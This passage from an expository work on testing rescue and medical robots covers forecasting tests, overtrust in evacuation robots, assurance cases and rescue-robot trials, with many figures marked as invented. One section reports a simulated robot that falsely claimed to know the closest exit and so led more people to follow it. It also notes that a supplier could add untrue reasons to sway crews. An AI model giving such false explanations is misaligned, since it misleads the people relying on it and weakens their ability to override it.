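People can still answer questions about the accident itself from memory. Someone who has read that the software placed the collision at the side can repeat the phrase without knowing what it implies. Langley and colleagues suggest measuring whether people can predict a system's behaviour in future situations after it has explained itself. When the new situations are altered versions of the old one, researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) lists it as a test of faithfulness.

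The best new cases are ones where a plausible but wrong explanation predicts something different from the correct one. If a Cruise car hit a large cardboard box squarely, in full view of its sensors, readers who believe that the car in the original accident drove on because it failed to recognise a person would expect it to pull over. Readers who understood Exponent's explanation would expect an emergency stop. If the software instead recognised a pedestrian correctly but wrongly located her at the side of the car just before impact, the first group would expect the car to stay where it was, while the second would know that it might drive on.

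The tester marks readers' predictions against the software's actual behaviour in these cases, not against the explanation. Otherwise a clear but false explanation would get a perfect score, because readers' predictions would match what it implies.

The fire service could show 60 officers the record of one retreat by the smoke robot, then ask each officer about ten new scenes. One group would get only the record. A second would also get the explanation, and a third would get the record and a description of the robot's equipment of the same length as the explanation. The results below are invented.

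| What the officers received | Right answers about new scenes | Average satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 112 of 200 (56%) | 2.9 |
| Record and text about equipment | 114 of 200 (57%) | 4.0 |
| Record and explanation | 158 of 200 (79%) | 4.1 |

Officers liked both texts, but only the explanation helped them predict the robot's behavior. A tester who asked only about satisfaction would have approved either text. Since each officer answered ten questions, the tester should compare the officers' individual scores.

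The replay is still needed after a good result on the reader's test, since a rule that improves officers' forecasts may not be the reason for this particular retreat. Engineers may also confirm the right cause but describe it in terms that no officer can use. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explaining systems, so the fire service has to set its own pass mark for the reader's test. It could, for example, require officers who have read the explanation to answer at least 75 per cent of questions about new scenes correctly, and to score at least 15 percentage points higher than those who have seen only the record.

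## Judging the three results together

Suppose the fire service has scored two robots on three tests (the figures are invented). With the first robot, crews forecast 99 per cent of its actions correctly, operators name its goal in 99 per cent of trials, and reviewers find the cause of 66 per cent of the actions they examine. The second robot scores 66, 99 and 99 per cent. Both average 88 per cent, but reviewers can't explain about a third of the first robot's actions they examine, while crews working beside the second robot wrongly forecast about a third of its actions. The average also isn't a rate of anything, because the three scores count actions, changes of plan and reviews respectively.

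The service should compare each score with the pass mark for that requirement. If a score falls short, the service can check whether another measure would prevent the harm that the requirement is meant to guard against. It can then accept the robot with an extra safeguard, accept it for a narrower operating envelope, or reject it.

### When a strong result can make up for a weak one

In the invented freeze test, operators named the smoke robot's goal often enough to pass at eight seconds but not at five, the contract's limit. The robot covers 2.5 metres in five seconds. If the supplier caps its speed at 0.3 metres per second, it covers 2.4 metres in eight seconds, so the crew gets the protection that the contract intended, but nine minutes of driving become fifteen. The 90 per cent pass mark still applies and the new time limit follows from the same hazard, so the service hasn't lowered its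 standard to suit the result. It should still run new trials, because people may find a slower robot's goal harder to identify.

Tighter physical limits can further reduce the need to read the robot's intent. If the robot moves very slowly when anyone is near and its bumper stops the motors at a touch too light to hurt, a firefighter can kneel beside it without knowing which room it is heading for. But the robot could still block her way out, and the officer outside still needs to know what it is doing.

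A perfect explainability score can't protect her in this way, because an explanation given after an accident can't prevent that accident. Exponent's report on the Cruise car came months after the pedestrian was hurt. Explanations can prevent a second accident with the same cause. They can also help before the first if engineers investigate every surprise in a training building, where the robot runs into dummies. The benefit is then better forecasts, which the service can measure.

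| Missing requirement | What the partner can no longer do | Safeguard that could make up for it | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Choose where to stand, which rooms to assign and when to expect the robot back | Limits on speed and force; a zone that people keep out of | The robot blocks an exit or leaves a room unsearched; someone has to enter the zone |
| Interpretability | Tell whether to intervene | The robot stops after each change of plan and waits for approval | Delay; approval given without understanding; no radio link |
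| Explainability | Correct the cause, or learn from the event what to expect next time | Withdraw the robot after any serious unexplained action; use it only in well-tested conditions | The first accident still happens; the cause may return; injured people get no answer |

A safeguard is useful only if it works when the first defence has failed. Suppose the robot turns towards a firefighter 1,000 times, and she fails to foresee 50 of the turns and fails to read 100 of them from its movement (these figures are also invented). If the two kinds of failure were independent, both would occur in about 5 turns. But suppose 200 of the turns happen in thick smoke, including 40 of those she fails to foresee and 80 of those she fails to read. Even if the failures are independent within the smoke, both occur in 200 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 turns, more than three times the first estimate. Testers should therefore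 test a safeguard in the conditions in which the first defence failed.

Many safeguards also depend on a person. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a table for checking this dependence. For each part of a task, designers note who could perform it, who could support the performer, and how reliably each could do so. They might find, for example, that the colleague assigned to watch the robot from the doorway is also handling the hose, which makes the plan look much weaker.

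### What working together requires

Some researchers would object to trading the requirements against each other at all, because a machine that lacks any of them is not really a partner. Their argument starts from joint activity, in which what each party does depends on what the other does. Johnson and colleagues build on a 2004 account of joint activity by Klein and others, who set ten challenges for making machines team players. A rescuer who plans her moves around the robot's has to foresee what it will do, which requires predictability. Plans change, so she also needs to see the robot's status and intentions, which requires interpretability. Both rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that bear on their shared task. When an event shows that an assumption was wrong, somebody has to find out why before the two can rely on that common ground again, which requires explainability.

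The last step is weaker than the others. Coactive design, Johnson and colleagues' method, has three requirements of its own: observability, predictability and directability. Observability means letting others see relevant aspects of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. This is close to interpretability, although Johnson and colleagues place inferring a goal from movement under predictability. They do not list explainability separately. In a field study, scientists working with a robot in a desert wondered why it had made certain decisions, and Johnson and colleagues classed this as a problem of prediction.

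Search dogs support the same conclusion, since handlers work closely with animals that never give reasons. The joint-activity argument therefore gives good reason to think that a rescuer needs predictability and interpretability while she works beside the robot. The case for explainability rests more on the period between missions, when a fire service has to correct the robot and answer for its actions. Johnson and colleagues also want designers to provide enough of each property for the work at hand rather than as much as possible, which allows some of the trade-offs in the table.

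Directability is the ability to redirect the system, and none of the three requirements provides it. A rescuer may know that the robot turns back in dense smoke, see on the tablet that it is turning back, and learn the next day why it did, yet have no way to make it wait beside a casualty. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a way and therefore needs to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a rescuer who sends a robot ahead needs to be able to recall it.

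As they use it, the term covers warnings and suggestions in both directions as well as commands. The robot might warn the rescuer about a weak floor, and she might suggest that it try the kitchen first. For safety, the first command to test is "stop". The tester signals the operator to stop the robot at moments the operator can't predict, and measures how far the robot travels before it halts. In an invented example, if the operator takes two seconds to react and another 1.5 to find the button, and the robot takes half a second to brake, it travels two metres at its original speed. Some runs should include a broken radio link, and others a place where stopping is the wrong choice, such as the only doorway out. An operator who can stop the robot but can't tell what it is doing has to guess when to press the button.

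### Counting acceptances and overrides separately

Even a partner who can override the robot may not do so when she should. In a 2004 review of trust in automation, Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. They also consider how finely a person's trust follows differences in performance. A crew that trusts the smoke robot in dry rooms and checks the wet ones by hand follows those differences more finely than a crew that trusts it moderately everywhere.

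Trust is an attitude, but people get hurt because of what they do. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that people's recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts of what they did. The fire service should therefore measure reliance by observing what crews do. Suppose a tester has the robot report 200 rooms as fully searched and arranges for 40 of those reports to be wrong. The crew can accept each report or search the room again. The results for two crews are invented.

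| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances, out of 160 sound reports | 160 (100%) | 130 (81%) |
| Correct overrides, out of 40 false reports | 0 (0%) | 30 (75%) |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |

Both crews decide correctly 80 per cent of the time, but crew A accepts everything and so leaves 40 rooms improperly searched. Crew B leaves only 10, though it needlessly searches 30 others again. Crew B therefore does better whenever missing a room is worse than searching one needlessly, as it surely is when someone may be lying in the missed room.

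The false reports must contain something the crew could notice, such as a wet floor or a warning on the tablet. Otherwise, the crew could catch them only by luck. The tester also needs enough false reports. A robot that is wrong about one room in fifty would produce only four in 200 rooms, too few to show whether the crew catches them.

A crew can also appear to rely on a robot when they would have made the same decisions without it. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues) describes a virtual-reality test with a baseline for this. A robot shows participants round a building, makes two obvious navigation errors, and is with them when a gunman attacks. It then tells some participants that it will power down, and gives the others a series of bad recommendations, ending with an attempt to lead them towards an exit near the gunman. The difference between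 the groups shows how much the robot's advice contributes to participants' bad decisions.

### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on misplaced reliance, in which a robot guided people to a room before a staged fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers sat in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

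All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. In further exploratory studies, an experimenter told some people that the robot had broken down, and the robot pointed others to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in the dark-room test still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 3 of the 42 volunteers in the whole project left by the marked exit.

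Thirteen people is a small sample, and by the formula for clean runs, the true rate of following after a failure could be as low as 79 per cent. Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake in the main experiment, since it pointed to a real exit and people could reasonably think that an emergency robot had information they lacked. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see that the robot's advice was poor.

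The researchers thought that the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that the participants may have known they were in no real danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how people would behave in a real fire.

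The same group got a very different result online. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, gave people 30 seconds to leave a simulated office in an emergency. Seventy-one per cent followed the robot if it had earlier led them straight to a meeting room, compared with 24 per cent if it had taken a roundabout route. An apology or promise straight after the detour made no significant difference, but the same words during the emergency persuaded many people to follow the robot. So did the message "This exit is closer". That exit was about as far away as the marked one, but nobody tried to check.

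Real smoke and a robot in the room may explain part of the gap. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may hand responsibility to the machine. But results also vary between simulations. In one that Wagner reports, 60 per cent of participants followed a robot that had made a mistake, but under 12 per cent did when they also saw a crowd running the other way.

In later physical studies, most people also followed a guide robot when an alarm sounded. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) tested 112 people across several conditions, and 95 per cent followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a study of one condition, found that 12 of 14 did so. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency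 Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical study in virtual reality and found closely matching choices of exit, which makes it harder to dismiss every simulation as unrealistic. None of these results establishes how often people follow a robot after watching it fail, as they surprisingly did in the 2016 experiment.

Explanations can make matters worse by persuading people to trust an unreliable system. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, used a simulated robot that had made mistakes and then pointed away from a fleeing crowd. About 12 per cent of people followed it when it gave no message, and 44 per cent when it falsely claimed to know the closest exit, although both exits were equally far away. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the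 evacuation. A supplier could therefore get a crew to accept more of the system's advice by adding reasons to the tablet, whether or not they were true, and only the separate count of correct overrides would show the harm.

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, because a robot can't save people who ignore it. That is sensible if the robot is nearly always right, but it will probably make people less likely to override the robot when it is wrong. Firefighters have training that the volunteers lacked, so they may be less likely to follow a robot that is wrong. Still, a fire service should not assume that having seen the robot fail will protect a crew until it has tested whether crews override the robot during a realistic emergency.

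### Building the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Under SACE, the University of York's guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments, developers start from the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that could arise in it. They also have to argue that the system remains safe if it leaves that context. The smoke robot, for example, would leave its operating context if visibility fell below one metre.

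For the smoke robot, the main claim might be that trained crews can safely use it to search single floors within the operating envelope. Narrower claims support this one, each tied to a hazard. One is that the robot will not injure a firefighter by backing into her. The service supports that claim with the tests of the speed cap, bumper and stop button, and with the forecasting trials that included turns towards the crew. It lists the assumptions beside the evidence: the bumper is clean, the firefighter has had her two hours of training, and the radio works.

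Another claim is that crews will search wet rooms again by hand. The forecasting test shows that crews know where the robot fails, but not that they act on this knowledge, so the claim also needs the count of correct overrides. Explainability supports a further claim, that the service will find and remove the cause of any serious unexpected action before the robot works near people again. If reviewers find the cause in only 66 per cent of cases, that claim fails as it stands, but the claim about backing into people is unaffected. The service can also see exactly which claims a better forecasting score would repair.

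Even a well-organized assurance case can omit an important hazard, so someone independent of the supplier should look for missing hazards and for conditions in which each claim would fail, such as smoke that hides both the robot and its lights. The case must include failed tests as well as successful ones. Tests cannot determine what "safe enough" means, so a named officer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given how dangerous it would be to send firefighters in without the robot.

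### What to repeat after a change

Each piece of evidence in the case holds for a particular version of the software, kind of site and group of people. When one of these changes, the service has to know which evidence no longer holds, but it does not have to start again.

| Change | Predictability | Interpretability | Explainability | Stopping and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software | Replay saved scenes, then retest crews; redo any affected proofs and calibration | Repeat if goals, movements or displays may have changed | Repeat the replay test with the new version | Repeat the stop test; repeat the reliance test if the robot makes different errors |
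| New site | Repeat forecasts there; collect new calibration runs; check the assumptions behind any proof | Repeat if smoke, noise or sightlines differ | Check maps and recording; repeat the replay test if new causes could arise | Repeat the stop test where radio coverage or floors differ; repeat the reliance test if errors or warning signs differ |
| New crew | Repeat forecasts; proofs about the robot alone still hold | Repeat | Replay results still hold; repeat the reader's test if the readers are new | Repeat both |

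An old site that has changed also counts as a "new site". Wagner warns that if builders close a corridor or an exit and nobody updates the map, an evacuation robot could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. He expects such robots to need testing every year, as other emergency equipment often does. An annual test would also catch changes that nobody records, such as a crew that has forgotten much of its training or has grown used to accepting every report.

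If new software and a new crew arrive in the same month, the service should first test the new software with the old crew. Otherwise, if the forecasting score drops, nobody will know whether to retrain the people or send the software back.

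## A search-and-rescue robot, checked against all three

A fire crew that sends a robot into a damaged building has little time and few ways to understand what the robot is doing. Smoke hides its movements, thick walls can cut the radio link to the tablet, and a floor that may collapse keeps people from going in to look. Once the link is down and the robot is out of sight, the crew has only the predictions it made beforehand.

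### What current robots do on their own

The University of Maryland's RoboScout is a team of drones and four-legged robots that finds and assesses injured people. In November 2026 it won the $1.5 million top prize in the final of the Triage Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA had run for three years. Herschbach (2026) reports on the university's news site that the final simulated a military compound, a neighbourhood after a tornado and an attack on infrastructure, with actors and manikins as casualties.

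Tucker (2026), on the same site, describes a demonstration that summer with a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles and about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes on the course before two medics went in. The robots located and photographed casualties, and used cameras, radar and microphones to estimate their heart rate, alertness, breathing and injuries. One robot asked a casualty to move their arms, then said it had to assess others and that a medic would come soon. The findings appeared on the medics' tablets as coloured pins: red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. The medics used the pins to divide up the casualties before running in.

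The published accounts bear on all three requirements, but they contain no test of any of them.

| Requirement | What the accounts of RoboScout describe | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Robots that search and approach casualties by themselves | Whether anyone can forecast where a robot will go or whom it will miss |
| Interpretability | Speech that tells a casualty what the robot is about to do; pins that appear as findings arrive | Whether medics can tell what each robot is doing and which areas it has yet to search |
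| Explainability | Pictures and a list of injuries behind a pin | Whether a reviewer can establish why the software chose a colour, and what the event record contains |

The missing evidence on explainability matters most for the black pins, because medics may reach a living person last if the software marks that person as dead. Derek Paley, who leads the team, told Herschbach that the software combines live observations with historical data and deduces what the sensors cannot observe directly. A reviewer investigating a mistaken black pin would therefore have to find out whether a sensor missed a sign of life or the historical data outweighed it. A medic could catch some errors from the pictures, but one pin in the demonstration arrived before its pictures. Medics might also trust a pin too much, as most people in the evacuation experiment trusted the robot even after seeing it fail.

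A student who wrote code for the dogs' sensors told Tucker that nobody can predict how a robot will respond to "weird environments". This passing remark is not a measurement, but it is a good reason to include unfamiliar places in a forecasting test. The prize is mainly evidence of usefulness, since the judges assessed how well each system could help first responders. Both articles come from the winning team's own university.

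In April 2026 Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, described a trial in an empty shopping unit that stood in for a building with chemical, biological or radiological contamination. The robots had to find their way around and detect, sample and clean up the contamination. One drone could take swabs and spray decontaminant. Software from the company Createc ran a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles, which drive themselves unless an operator switches them to remote control.

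Dstl lists poor light, obstacles and hard-to-reach surfaces among the problems of working indoors. Air currents also cause problems for drones, and would make it harder for them to follow their planned paths exactly, as SANDO's safety proof assumes. The statement gives no results for any of the three requirements. It mentions the switch to remote control as a useful feature, but an operator needs a radio link to take over and has to know what the robot was doing.

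### A robot that reports against one that explains

Verhagen tested whether people working with a rescue robot benefit when it gives reasons as well as reporting what it does. In an online experiment, 72 people each worked with one of four versions of a simulated robot. Each person moved a figure around a map and had ten minutes to bring eight casualties to safety with the robot. The silent version sent messages only when it needed help. The transparent version reported its actions, findings and decisions, for example that it was moving to a certain area. The explaining version added a reason, such as that the area was the closest one not yet searched. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and sent fewer messages when time was short.

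Each participant played two games. In one, the person and the robot each had their own four casualties to rescue. In the other, they depended on each other because the robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell whether an injured baby was a boy or a girl. Verhagen paused each game twice and asked eight questions about the robot, such as where it was and which casualties it had found.

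| Version of the robot | Right answers, work divided | Right answers, work shared |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% |

Nearly all the questions had five possible answers, so when the work was divided, the silent robot's partners scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Reports from the robot more than doubled that score, and raised people's trust in the robot and their ratings of how well they understood it. Verhagen found no evidence that adding reasons to the reports further raised trust or understanding, or increased workload. Team performance did not differ significantly between the four versions.

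With only 18 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, so it does not settle whether the reasons helped. When the work was divided, the explaining robot's partners scored 5 percentage points higher than the transparent robot's, but the data are compatible with anything from 8 points lower to 18 points higher. When the work was shared, they scored 12 points higher. That difference would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but not after correcting for all six possible comparisons between the versions.

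The higher scores for shared work reflect more than closer attention. Two of the eight questions in that game asked what the robot could not do, and even the silent version revealed this when it asked for help. If the silent robot's partners went from guessing to answering both correctly, that would account for about 20 points of their 38-point rise.

A specifier would also want to know which requirement the reasons might help with, but the combined score doesn't show this. Only one question, in one of the games, was about what the robot would do next. The others were about its current action, its location, its limits and what it had already found or done. The experiment therefore can't settle Verhagen's hypothesis that people need explanations to predict a system.

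People whose robot gave reasons let it collect a larger share of the casualties they had found than people whose robot was silent. This probably avoided some duplicated work, because the simulated robot was competent. If a robot sometimes failed to collect people, relying on it in the same way could lead to deaths.

### Who makes the decisions that could cost lives

In another experiment, Verhagen studied robots that decide when to leave a decision to a person. Seventy-two people each supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, as they searched 14 offices. From time to time a decision came up, such as whether to send firefighters in to fetch a critically injured person. The software scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6, using formulas that Verhagen had derived from the ratings of 54 people. One robot left every decision that scored above 3.5 to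 the participant, while the other left only those that scored above 5.

For the decision to send in firefighters, the score starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.05 for each minute left before the building collapses. It also falls by 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and by 0.48 if the casualty is close to the source of the fire. With 40 minutes left and neither of the other deductions, the score is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot would leave this decision to the participant, and the more autonomous one would make it itself. Participants could overrule either robot's choice of who should decide.

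Overall, one robot passed 71 per cent of decisions to people and the other passed 19 per cent, yet only 53 per cent of participants noticed the difference. They answered an open question after the tasks, so a few may have noticed without mentioning it. Even so, the result is worrying for interpretability, because a supervisor who has not realised that the robot makes four out of five decisions is poorly placed to intervene. A fire service could test for this by pausing a run and asking the operator who will make the next decision.

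Whenever a robot allocated a decision, participants saw the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature of the situation, such as the temperature, had contributed to the score. The third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option rather than these contributions, and took more decisions back from the robots than either of the other groups.

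The feature display faithfully explained why a robot kept a decision, because it showed what had produced the score. The consequences, which Verhagen had written by hand before the study, played no part in the score but had more influence on what people did. A reviewer needs the features to establish why the robot kept a decision, and an officer deciding whether to take it back needs to know what is at stake.

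Taking back more decisions is an improvement only if they are the right ones. Verhagen held that people should decide when the score was 4.2 or higher, because the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding at about that level. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions that scored 4.2 or higher, participants took back only 27 per cent of them, so they intervened too little. Those who saw the consequences appeared to intervene more often as the score rose above 4.2, though Verhagen read this from a graph and did not test it separately.

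The explanations had no significant effect on trust or on the overall measure of human control. The result for human control is weak evidence of no effect, because the measure uses only the lowest of each person's five scores. If that score is for understanding the robot, as it most often was, a display that improves the person's interventions cannot raise the overall measure. Participants scored higher on human control with the less autonomous robot, agreed more with its allocations and trusted its ethics more. Of the 38 people who noticed the difference between the robots, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference.

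### A robot that proposes where to go next

Verhagen also built TEAMS, a system for a small wheeled robot, after discussions with firefighters who wanted robots to navigate by themselves but also wanted to keep explicit control. The operator marks doors, casualties and obstacles on a map. Software scores every place within range using 22 rules based on the firefighters' knowledge. Under one rule, a place scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is near both a door and a casualty. The robot proposes the three best places, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. A chart shows how the best and worst places compare on each factor.

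An operator who has chosen the destination can easily predict where the robot will go next, so this design could make the robot highly predictable to her. However, it requires her constant attention, and she can't choose the next destination if the radio link fails. Her choice also doesn't make the robot more predictable to a firefighter inside the building who can't see the tablet.

Four people tried both TEAMS and ordinary remote control, for up to 15 minutes each. They sat with their backs to a course that had cardboard walls and waste bins that stood in for casualties. Verhagen blurred the camera picture to imitate poor visibility.

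| Median result | TEAMS | Remote control |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.5 | 3 |
| Rooms explored | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Casualties found | 33% | 75% |

In interviews, the four users liked the suggested destinations and found steering by joystick frustrating. Another 26 people, who only watched screen recordings of the two systems, favoured remote control. They rated the operator's workload higher with TEAMS (50 out of 100, against 39 with remote control) and usability lower (47, against 65). They thought the operator would be less aware of the situation with TEAMS, though their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. An expert who had steered firefighting robots watched the same videos and agreed with the four users, but wanted the option of full manual control.

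Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor substitute for working with a robot. That is plausible because viewers cannot feel how hard a robot is to steer. But only four people used the robot, and they had watched a ten-minute introduction to TEAMS. The joystick also moved the robot in fixed steps, and two of the four complained that the camera picture lagged, so better remote control might have pleased them more.

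A fire service should give more weight to the number of casualties each group found than to either group's opinion. TEAMS users found fewer than half as many as the other group in the time allowed. This may be due to chance or lack of practice, since one TEAMS user found them all, but nobody should buy such a system based on the interviews. The participants were not asked to predict the robot's movements or identify the cause of an action, so the study did not measure the robot's predictability or explainability.

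### What more explanation changed in other rescue tests

*Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared different arrangements for explaining a robot's departures from its plan to its partner. The study used a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant played the remote robot. The robot explained every departure, explained only on request, or never explained. Another group could also get explanations on request, and had been subtly trained to ask for information.

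The training produced more communication than automatic explanations did, but it improved neither the team's performance nor its shared awareness of the situation. A moderate amount of explanation, volunteered by the robot, worked best. This suggests that the smoke robot's tablet should show "smoke hides far wall" automatically, so that an operator who is answering the radio doesn't also have to request the reason.

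The best amount of detail also depends on how much time the reader has. *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) reports experiments in which people planned wilderness searches with drones, using displays that showed different amounts of detail about the software. In one experiment, transparency ratings rose with detail up to a point, then fell. The most detailed display led to the most accurate but slowest decisions. In a second experiment, it was rated the most transparent of the fixed displays, so the point at which detail becomes excessive seems to vary. An officer planning a day's search of a mountainside has time for slow, accurate decisions, but the smoke robot's operator has five seconds.

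Two master's theses from Delft tested changes in what a robot explains, and neither found a significant gain in performance. *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022) compared explanations suited to a team leader with explanations in randomly chosen styles. The 46 participants trusted the robot more and felt they understood it better when the explanations suited their role, but they did not rescue significantly more people or know significantly more about the situation.

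*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024) tested a robot that adjusted its behaviour according to how trustworthy its software rated the person working with it. Some of the 40 participants received explanations of this rating and its effects, while the others learned only what the robot was doing. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or performance. Groups of this size can miss moderate benefits, so neither thesis shows that explanations are useless. A fire service that wants to pay for explanations still needs evidence that they help its own crews do something better.

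People may learn more about a robot's limits by working closely with it than from its messages. In a further experiment by Verhagen, a simulated robot gave 80 people bad advice during a rescue. Trust returned to its earlier level among people who worked independently of the robot, but not among those who carried out actions jointly with it. In the joint teams, trust most closely matched how trustworthy the robot actually was. These results came from a simulation, and Verhagen calls them first evidence, but they are still a good reason for crews to train by doing tasks with the robot, including ones where it makes mistakes, rather than only watching it.

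### The smoke robot's results

The fire service now has results from the smoke robot's acceptance test. The results are invented, and the trial counts are already adjusted for repeated answers from the same person. The supplier has redesigned the tablet after operators failed to name the goal often enough within five seconds. To pass each measure, the robot needs a score whose 95 per cent interval has a lower end of at least 90 per cent.

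| Requirement | Conditions | Correct | Score | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability: next action | Clear air | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86–98% | Not established |
| Predictability: next action | Smoke | 21 of 30 | 70% | 52–83% | Fails |
| Interpretability: current goal | Both | 98 of 100 | 98% | 93–99% | Passes |
| Explainability: confirmed cause | Both | 20 of 30 | 67% | 49–81% | Fails |

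The robot passes only on interpretability. Crews' forecasts in clear air may well be good enough, since the interval includes 90 per cent, but 60 trials with three errors are too few to establish that, and crews would have needed 59 right answers to pass. The intervals for forecasts in smoke and for causes lie entirely below 90 per cent, so a longer test of the same robot would be very unlikely to turn either result into a pass.

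A crew working in smoke will misjudge about three in ten of the robot's moves, and success in clear air doesn't reduce that risk. If the supplier adds the two sets of forecasts together, crews are right in 78 of 90 trials, or 87 per cent, with an interval from 78 to 92, and the robot appears close enough to passing that a little more training might be sufficient.

The combined figure also depends on how many of the trials are run in smoke. Suppose the testers had run 400 trials in clear air and crews had again been right in 95 per cent of them. Adding the same 30 trials in smoke gives 401 right answers out of 430, or 93 per cent, with the lower end of the interval just above 90. The robot would pass, although its behaviour in smoke had not changed. The service should therefore decide before the test which conditions need their own pass mark.

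Operators did half of the goal readings in smoke and made one error in each half, so pooling the halves hides no difference in error rate. Either half alone would be slightly too small to pass.

The robot's poor explainability also makes crews' forecasts harder to improve. Crews may misjudge its moves in smoke because they have misunderstood a rule, and training could help with that. But if the sensor is registering walls that are not there, no training will let a firefighter foresee the turn. To tell which is happening, reviewers have to find out why the robot made each of the nine moves that crews failed to forecast, and at their present success rate they would confirm a cause for about six.

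The supplier should therefore start by sorting the ten failed reviews by what went wrong. If the event record lacked the information, the software has to log more. If the record was complete but reviewers named the wrong cause, they need better tools or training. If the replay did not reproduce the original action, engineers have to fix the replay before anyone can judge the reviewers.

### A restricted use that the service could defend

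These results do not support using the robot beside firefighters, even in clear air. The service could argue for sending it to search a floor in clear air when the structure is too unstable for people to enter, since nobody in the crew would then have to predict its next move to stay safe. The crew would also keep well clear of the doorway it returns through, because in the earlier stopping example it travelled two metres before the operator could halt it.

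The operator would watch the tablet and stop the robot if its goal was wrong. This relies on the one requirement the robot passed, and it works only while the radio link holds, as it did during all the goal readings. The robot must therefore stop by itself when it loses the link, and the service has to test that separately. Nobody should go onto an unstable floor to fetch the robot, even if the crew may lose it.

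Casualties cannot keep out of the robot's way and have had no training. The service would therefore have to test the limits on the robot's speed and force. It could also copy RoboScout's spoken announcements, after checking that frightened people understand them. No crew can search the rooms again by hand, so the officer has to treat a report of an empty room as meaning only that the robot found nobody, and send the robot or a drone through again if possible.

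The rule of withdrawing the robot after any serious unexplained action might often take it out of use, because one cause in three is still unconfirmed. The service should include that downtime when it works out what the robot costs.

The service should not extend the same permission to smoke-filled floors, even on the condition that nobody goes in, until the supplier has changed the robot or its training and crews have passed a new test in smoke. Smoke is where a crew is most likely to follow the robot, because a person it finds there may have only minutes to live. The firefighters would then be working beside a machine whose next move they misjudge about three times in ten.

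To work beside people in clear air, the robot would still have to pass a longer forecasting test and the separate test of turns towards the crew.

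## Medical systems, checked against all three

People who use medical machines can usually observe them better than the crew of the smoke robot, who may lose sight of it within a minute. A surgeon supervising a robot can watch through its camera, and someone with diabetes may wear the same insulin pump for years. Both still need to know what the machine is about to do, because nobody can undo a cut or take back insulin once it is under the skin.

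### Machines that act and machines that advise

An insulin controller changes the pump's rate without anyone having to act, even while its wearer sleeps. A program that recommends a dose to a doctor has no effect until the doctor prescribes that dose. RoboScout's coloured pins were also only advice to medics.

The experiments on clinicians described below all tested software that gives advice. For machines that act, their negative results are a better guide than their positive ones. An explanation that doesn't help a doctor who has over a minute to reject a bad dose is unlikely to help a surgeon who has two seconds to stop a clip applier, and even one that helps the doctor may be useless to the surgeon, who has no time to read it. We can't infer much from either result about someone who has worn a pump for years and studies its record at leisure, because the doctors had only a few cases in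 which to get used to the software.

### A surgical robot steered by written instructions

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes two tubes with clips, cuts them, and then frees the organ. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does the clipping and cutting by itself. One neural network, the high-level policy, selects the next step and writes it as an instruction. A second, the low-level policy, turns the instruction into movement.

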